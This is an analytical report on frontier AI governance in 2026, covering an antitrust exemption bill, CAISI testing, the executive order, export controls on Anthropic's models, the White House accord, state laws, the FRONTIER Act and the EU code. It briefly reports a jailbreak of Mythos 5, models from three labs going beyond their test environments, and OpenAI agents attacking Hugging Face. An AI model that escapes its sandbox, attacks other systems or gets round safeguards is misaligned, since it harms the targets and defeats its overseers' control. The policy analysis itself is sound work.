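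The bill's limits on coordinated delays are weaker than they look. The companies must notify the Justice Department but do not need its approval, and the department must keep the notice secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and has no expiry date. Its ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. A price-fixing scheme would fail the purpose test anyway, but a boycott might not. The bill covers limits on developing "artificial intelligence", without specifying that it must be the companies' own. Read literally, it might protect a lab and a cloud provider that agreed to deny computing power to an uncertified competitor, if they could show safety was their purpose.

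| Agreement | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | Probably lawful | Protected if it addresses a listed risk |
| Refusal to certify non-members | Depends on whether they can do business without a certificate | Not protected as an information exchange, but possibly protected as a limit on AI development |
| Joint cap on training | Possibly illegal per se | Protected after notice, if the companies can prove their purpose |

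The Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. Schiff's announcement said the bill would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of "high-risk" models, although the bill also covers training and does not use that term. Google was the only frontier developer the sponsors listed as an endorser.

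The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and supporters introduced a companion bill in the House. They had also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that bill. When the consumers sued in September, they noted in their complaint that Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

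### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the most detailed case for the bill, which its authors helped to develop through the Law Reform Institute. They argue that company lawyers stop researchers from talking to their counterparts at other companies because nobody can quickly tell them what is legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and a formal opinion from either agency can take months. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

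It is hard to know how much of this silence is due to legal concerns. Just Security accepts that commercial and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart, and the companies cooperate when they want to. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together in April against Chinese copying, and by September they were planning a standards body.

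Most of the antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. Several thought the rule of reason could already separate useful cooperation from collusion. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when the technology changes, while Congress may leave a bad exemption in place for years.

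Just Security replies that guidance binds only the agencies, so it would not stop claims under state law or private lawsuits such as the one the four consumers filed. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the next year.

The experts are probably right that guidance would be enough for sharing test methods and warnings about attacks, because the companies would have a good defence if anyone sued. Guidance would not be enough for a joint slowdown, because the companies might not be allowed to present a defence at all. The part of the bill that covers joint slowdowns therefore adds the most to existing law, but it would also be the most useful part to a cartel.

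### Would it license a cartel?

Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid falling behind the other two. If they all agree to spend $6 billion, none falls behind and each saves $4 billion a year, but their customers wait longer for better models. Someone worried about superintelligence might support the same agreement because it slows development.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that companies asking for regulations and an antitrust exemption together want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", a personal opinion reported by Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached federal regulators as well as Congress. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the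 AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

The Justice Department, which would receive the notices, has been less hostile. Semafor reported in April that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the department's antitrust division, was open to "creative solutions" but still wanted to crack down on unlawful collaboration. He did not take a position on the labs' work against copying.

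Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" because the companies carry the burden of proof and have to notify the department. The burden of proof is a serious obstacle to abuse, since the labs could lose their protection over a single internal email celebrating the $4 billion in savings. It may even be too strict. An honest company that also wants to save money could struggle to prove that its motive was almost pure, and its lawyers might still advise against taking part.

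The secret notice is a much weaker safeguard. A start-up that lost access to computing power might never learn that its suppliers had filed one. If the companies could prove their purpose, the Attorney General could not stop the agreement merely because it badly damaged competition. Congress could fix most of these problems by extending the ban on boycotts to coordinated delays, setting a time limit, and publishing the notices with sensitive details removed.

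Congress could also set the delay itself, as Amodei proposed in November when he called for a waiting period for using new models in research. Companies that obey a statute do not need to agree with each other, so they would not need an exemption. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first. Ferguson would presumably still object to the regulation, but Congress rather than the labs would decide how long the delay lasted and which companies had to observe it.

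## The US government's voluntary and unpublished testing framework

The federal government already tests frontier models without new legislation, but only with the developers' consent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also updated the first two agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models from all five companies before and after release.

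### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI mainly checks whether a model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons. Testing only the version that customers use would measure the model and its safeguards together. If that version completed 2 of 100 hacking tasks and refused the rest, testers could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguards were blocking it. If a version without safeguards completed 70, the public's protection would depend almost entirely on the safeguards, and anyone who got around them would have a powerful hacking tool. Developers therefore often give outside evaluators a version with reduced safeguards as well as the finished product.

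CAISI can do little about a bad test result. It is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model, order changes or postpone a release. It can warn the developer, as well as parts of the government that do have such powers.

CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But CAISI can download such a model only once it is available to everyone.

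NIST also wants CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help the United States dominate international standards. That job fits awkwardly with testing, because CAISI might hesitate to publish a damaging result about an American model. Its leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted only four days as director.

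The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although its website still uses CAISI in places. NIST gives no date for the change. The most likely explanation is an order that Trump signed on 29 September, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

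### The executive order of 2 June

In early May the administration was reportedly considering pre-clearance for new models, a form of product approval. A month later it ruled that out. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed it privately on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the result as a scaled-back version of the May draft. However, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that it is nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May.

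Most of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It tells officials to develop secret tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

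- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports generally describe the period as a review before public release. The public may have to wait longer. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and the partners received it on 1 October, the order would not determine when ordinary customers could buy it.

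The threshold is also narrower than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic proposed, because it depends only on hacking. A model excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. CAISI, which the order never mentions, could still test that model under its own agreements. The order gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and has them consult NIST. On the same day, OpenAI published its plan to make CAISI's tests mandatory.

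The order directs officials and places no duty on companies. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A standard clause near the end states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that believed officials had reviewed its model unfairly, or had steered trusted partners towards a competitor, could not sue under the order.

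### The export licence for Claude

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely that week, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. As Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check users' nationalities.

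The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) wrote that the department reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. Officials worried that China could use it. Anthropic said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or to share them with foreigners inside the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted.

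In June 2026 an American AI company needed a licence, in the strict sense, to offer its best models to foreigners, and in practice it could not offer them to Americans either. Neither the promise in the executive order nor Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI prevented the ban. The promise limits only what officials can do under section 3, and export controls rest on a separate law.

This is strong evidence that the government can take a model off the market, but weaker evidence that voluntary testing works as a permission system, because Amazon reportedly raised the alarm and the framework did not exist yet. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, which looks more like a permission system. A drug regulator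 does much the same when it withdraws a medicine and lets it return after the manufacturer fixes the problem, although a drug company can read the rules beforehand.

Other developers then showed the government their models before release. According to Forlini, officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given them early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both cases are weak evidence that the export controls prompted this, since the two companies had agreed to testing before the controls and might have done the same anyway. Still, Anthropic's experience gave every developer a good reason to avoid surprising the government. The order doesn't make testing a condition of federal contracts, but a company deciding whether to volunteer has to consider what officials might do if it declines.

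### A framework for invited companies

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

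On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that those three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the draft changed after the three labs commented. Forlini could not establish whether the version at the meeting was final, but found that the White House had no plans to publish it.

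The framework is voluntary, but companies that know its contents have an advantage. Suppose two developers finish training similar models on 1 March. One attended the briefing and has already agreed to the government's security and confidentiality terms, so its 30-day review starts immediately and ends on 31 March. The other needs three weeks to learn the terms and negotiate them, so its review ends on 21 April. If each model would earn $10 million a week, the delay loses the second developer $30 million and gives its competitor three extra weeks to sign up customers. The second developer could skip the review, but it would risk a sudden order like the one Anthropic received.

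Trusted partners could increase the advantage. The order's examples of critical infrastructure include hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and a developer that gets its model to such organisations first may keep them as customers. Companies that commented on the draft may also have steered it towards procedures they already follow. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because they cannot compare the framework with the companies' earlier practices.

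This advantage has limits. Any developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and a start-up far below the threshold has nothing to comply with. The White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading labs. But a company first has to know whom to ask and what it would be agreeing to. Semafor noted that firms without a briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to take part.

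Some of the secrecy is sensible. Publishing the hacking tests would let developers game them, which Hassabis also wanted to prevent by keeping tests secret, and would show foreign governments what worries the NSA. But the White House could publish how to apply, how long each step takes, what security it requires and how it chooses trusted partners without revealing the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Because of the secrecy, the public also cannot judge whether the reviews are any good.

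### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is public, unlike the testing framework. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

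1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
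4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The weakness is that the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to block 60% of dangerous requests and its filter does so, the filter is working as intended, even though 40% get through. A common standard would have to set a limit on how many may get through, which the accord leaves to future meetings between the companies. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which allows the evaluator shopping that Anthropic warned about in June.

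Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has almost no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements and no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue businesses for deceiving customers, might sue a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one, but the promises are vague enough to make that difficult.

The accord does not keep anyone out of the market, because a company that hasn't signed can release whatever it likes. That could change if Congress made the accord law, and the signatories wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The four layers would then be a greater burden for a small company than for Google, so the effect would depend largely on which companies the law covered.

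### The case for self-policing

The administration's main argument for keeping all this voluntary is that regulation would slow American companies down. In the executive order, Trump attributes the country's lead in AI to its industry's talent and his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". When he signed the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President J. D. Vance also advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

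Voluntary testing, like a private standards body, has the advantage of speed. The administration produced a framework in 60 days, and Congress might have taken much longer. A company can also leave if it finds the process useless. BGR thought a voluntary framework was a workable place to start, although it expected some disagreement about the 30 days.

But the argument assumes that companies without regulation are free to release their models, and in June Anthropic was not. Officials will evidently intervene when they are alarmed enough, even if they haven't published their criteria. A published rule with a deadline and a right of appeal would formally restrict companies more, but it would also restrict officials. A developer with a single product and no contacts in the White House could easily be better off under such a rule.

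## State disclosure laws and the FRONTIER Act

The White House keeps its voluntary framework private, but California, New York and Illinois have public, binding rules that require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace most of these rules with federal ones and let the commerce secretary stop a dangerous model.

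### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts any later fine-tuning toward that total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26, all from xAI and OpenAI. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so the true number was probably higher.

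A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside testers and protects unreleased model weights. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It counts only if the model caused it by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or by escaping human control. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

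Because the law penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, it gives them an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to have outside experts test every model for biological risks could be fined for skipping one, while a company that promises only to consider outside testing faces much less risk of a fine. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

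Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, apparently without injuring anyone. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

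SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales.

### New York and Illinois

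Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but it adds an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules and charges developers for its costs.

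Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law stops Illinois cities from making their own AI rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
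|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

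None of these laws is a licence in the ordinary sense, because a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. New York's comes closest in form, since a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the law does not let the office reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar statement, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

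The Illinois auditor cannot block a release either, and checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said a company could keep all its promises and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### Did the companies write the rules?

CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and would have regulated auditors and operators of large computing clusters. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires a shutdown switch. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed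 it, and they dropped a similar one from RAISE after fierce opposition.

One explanation is that the companies had their existing practices written into law. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul sought to scale back the RAISE Act after the technology industry lobbied against it.

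The other explanation is that legislators chose rules they knew were workable. SB 53 also states that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent or inadequate, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory. Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CSIS describes a coevolution in which the same few companies, academics and campaign groups shaped the companies' frameworks, the state bills and the EU's rules at about the same time.

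Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that AI companies were divided over the bill, though Anthropic was an early supporter. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies follow federal or global guidelines instead. Anthropic also backed RAISE.

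Both companies supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. The industry group TechNet objected to the audits. Dougherty reported its argument that, without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". OpenAI supported the bill because it wanted similar state laws as the basis for a federal one.

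The record suggests that industry could usually get the strictest provisions removed but did not dictate the rest. If the leading labs had written their existing practices into law, Illinois would probably not require an annual audit, although the audit is mild because it checks a company against its own promises. These laws also do little to keep newcomers out, because a company with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of the duties. If this is regulatory capture, the companies gained weak rules rather than protection from competitors.

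### Who checks the frameworks?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

In November 2026 a group led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, published a more favourable assessment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that legislating too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows the government to check their claims. The group considers this a critical first step, partly because the evidence should help governments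 write better laws later.

But the group also thinks that California needs better outside evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, it was still advising the state on which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. (Three contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

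The wording of SB 53 mostly supports the critics. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risks, but the law does not let it inspect a model or demand a test, so the state still relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they report.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would fill some of these gaps. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations (the printed text has "10✖26", which plainly means 10^26) and then sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years.

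| Tier | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed evaluator |

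The bill would apply to some companies earlier in their growth than the state laws do. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, earned $20 million a year and spent $1.2 billion over three years would count as large under the bill, but not under California's law. But the most expensive duty would apply only to companies that can easily afford it.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is a serious flaw. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

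The bill improves on SB 53 in two ways. The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would leave developers less room to be vague. Incident reports would also cover any loss of control and any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

Under the bill, developers would assess their models using their own frameworks and publish the results no later than release. OpenAI's June blueprint would require a government test before release, but the bill does not. The earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan implied a budget for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre and relies mainly on private evaluators.

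### Licensed evaluators

The bill calls these evaluators independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, whereas the yearly auditor would check only whether a developer had kept its promises. The evaluator would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not get the findings softened before the department saw them.

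Developers would still choose their own evaluators, so they could shop for a lenient one, which worries Anthropic. But an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives evaluators a strong incentive to be strict. The bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens that incentive but may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job.

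The standard they would apply is more troubling, because safeguards are acceptable under it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $20 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. But the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, and the victims of the disaster might get none.

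A developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the evaluator's recommendations, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting them. The requirement to hire an evaluator would not start until a year after the department had licensed one with room for new clients. This avoids punishing developers for a shortage of evaluators, but a slow department could postpone the whole system.

### How the government could stop a model

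If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's release, internal use or further development with or without such a report. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. If the developer received the order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. The developer could not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional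 grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for six weeks before a judge reviewed it.

This is a power to prohibit, and the government bears the burden of proof, so it does not make the bill a licensing scheme for models. The test may be easier to meet than it sounds, though. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

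Orders would also cover modified versions of a model and, by default, later models trained substantially on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded an open-weight model could generally keep using it.

The bill would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from using any other power to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if someone tried. This would give companies some protection from sudden orders like the export controls on Claude in June, but officials could still issue such orders by citing a different reason, such as keeping the model away from China.

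### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the three state laws do. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and apply general laws. Because the bill has no whistleblower provisions, California's would probably survive.

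State attorneys general could sign up to receive federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million for each day they continue. States would lose control of the rules but could seek stronger penalties.

The bill has the same timing problem that Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint. It sets no delay for preemption but would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rule that day, while the federal replacement would not be due until 1 March 2028. Illinois's first audits might never happen. A state could argue that its existing rules are not "new" obligations, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, so the courts would probably have to decide.

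### Prospects in the next Congress

OpenAI supports the bill, even though it includes a power to block releases, which the company's June blueprint ruled out. The bill also includes much of what Anthropic proposed that month, such as licensed evaluators and provisional orders that lapse. But by November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and this bill would prevent states from exceeding its requirements on the subjects the state laws address.

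If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to CSIS, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a light federal law that overrides "cumbersome" state ones, so preemption would be the supporters' best offer to the administration. In return, the administration would have to accept compulsory audits and a limit on the president's power to restrict models. Legislators from California, New York and Illinois would object to preemption because the bill would replace rules their states have already passed.

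## The EU code of practice, and standards in Britain and Australia

The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary stop a dangerous model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a similar power since 2 August 2026. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the duties of frontier developers in a few general sentences, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Commission can still judge Meta's models against it.

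### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, as CSIS points out, so stopping just below the threshold may not exempt a developer from the rules.

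The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but only three above 10^26 almost a year later. The EU also has no revenue test, so a small lab with a model of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and sales of $60 million would be exempt under Anthropic's proposal but not in Europe. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model generally takes on the EU duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

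Developers of these models have four main duties: to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model from theft and cyberattack. The systemic risks include hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A model that helped someone manipulate an election without injuring anyone could therefore count as dangerous in Europe, though probably not in California.

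### How the code differs from a harmonised standard

*Article 55.2* of the Act gives developers three ways to show that they meet these duties.

| Method | Who writes it | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consultation | A developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | In use since August 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | None yet for frontier models |
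| Developer's own demonstration | The developer | None until the Commission has assessed it | Available to Meta and others that have not signed |

A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, and the Commission has to show otherwise. This presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so a standard for hacking tests would not help a developer accused of ignoring loss of control. *Recital 117* adds that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must first judge the standard suitable.

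Following the code does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The developer can cite its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still find that it had broken the Act. Developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published.

In practice the difference is smaller. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that for companies that follow the code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. The Commission must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that stays out has to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

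The Commission has started to treat the voluntary code rather like legislation. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would with a statute, and produces a detailed checklist.

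### Who wrote the code and who refused it

Independent experts wrote the code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped write the safety chapter, as did Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper that considered licensing frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, recommended the code to companies: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). A critic might use the same words to describe regulatory capture.

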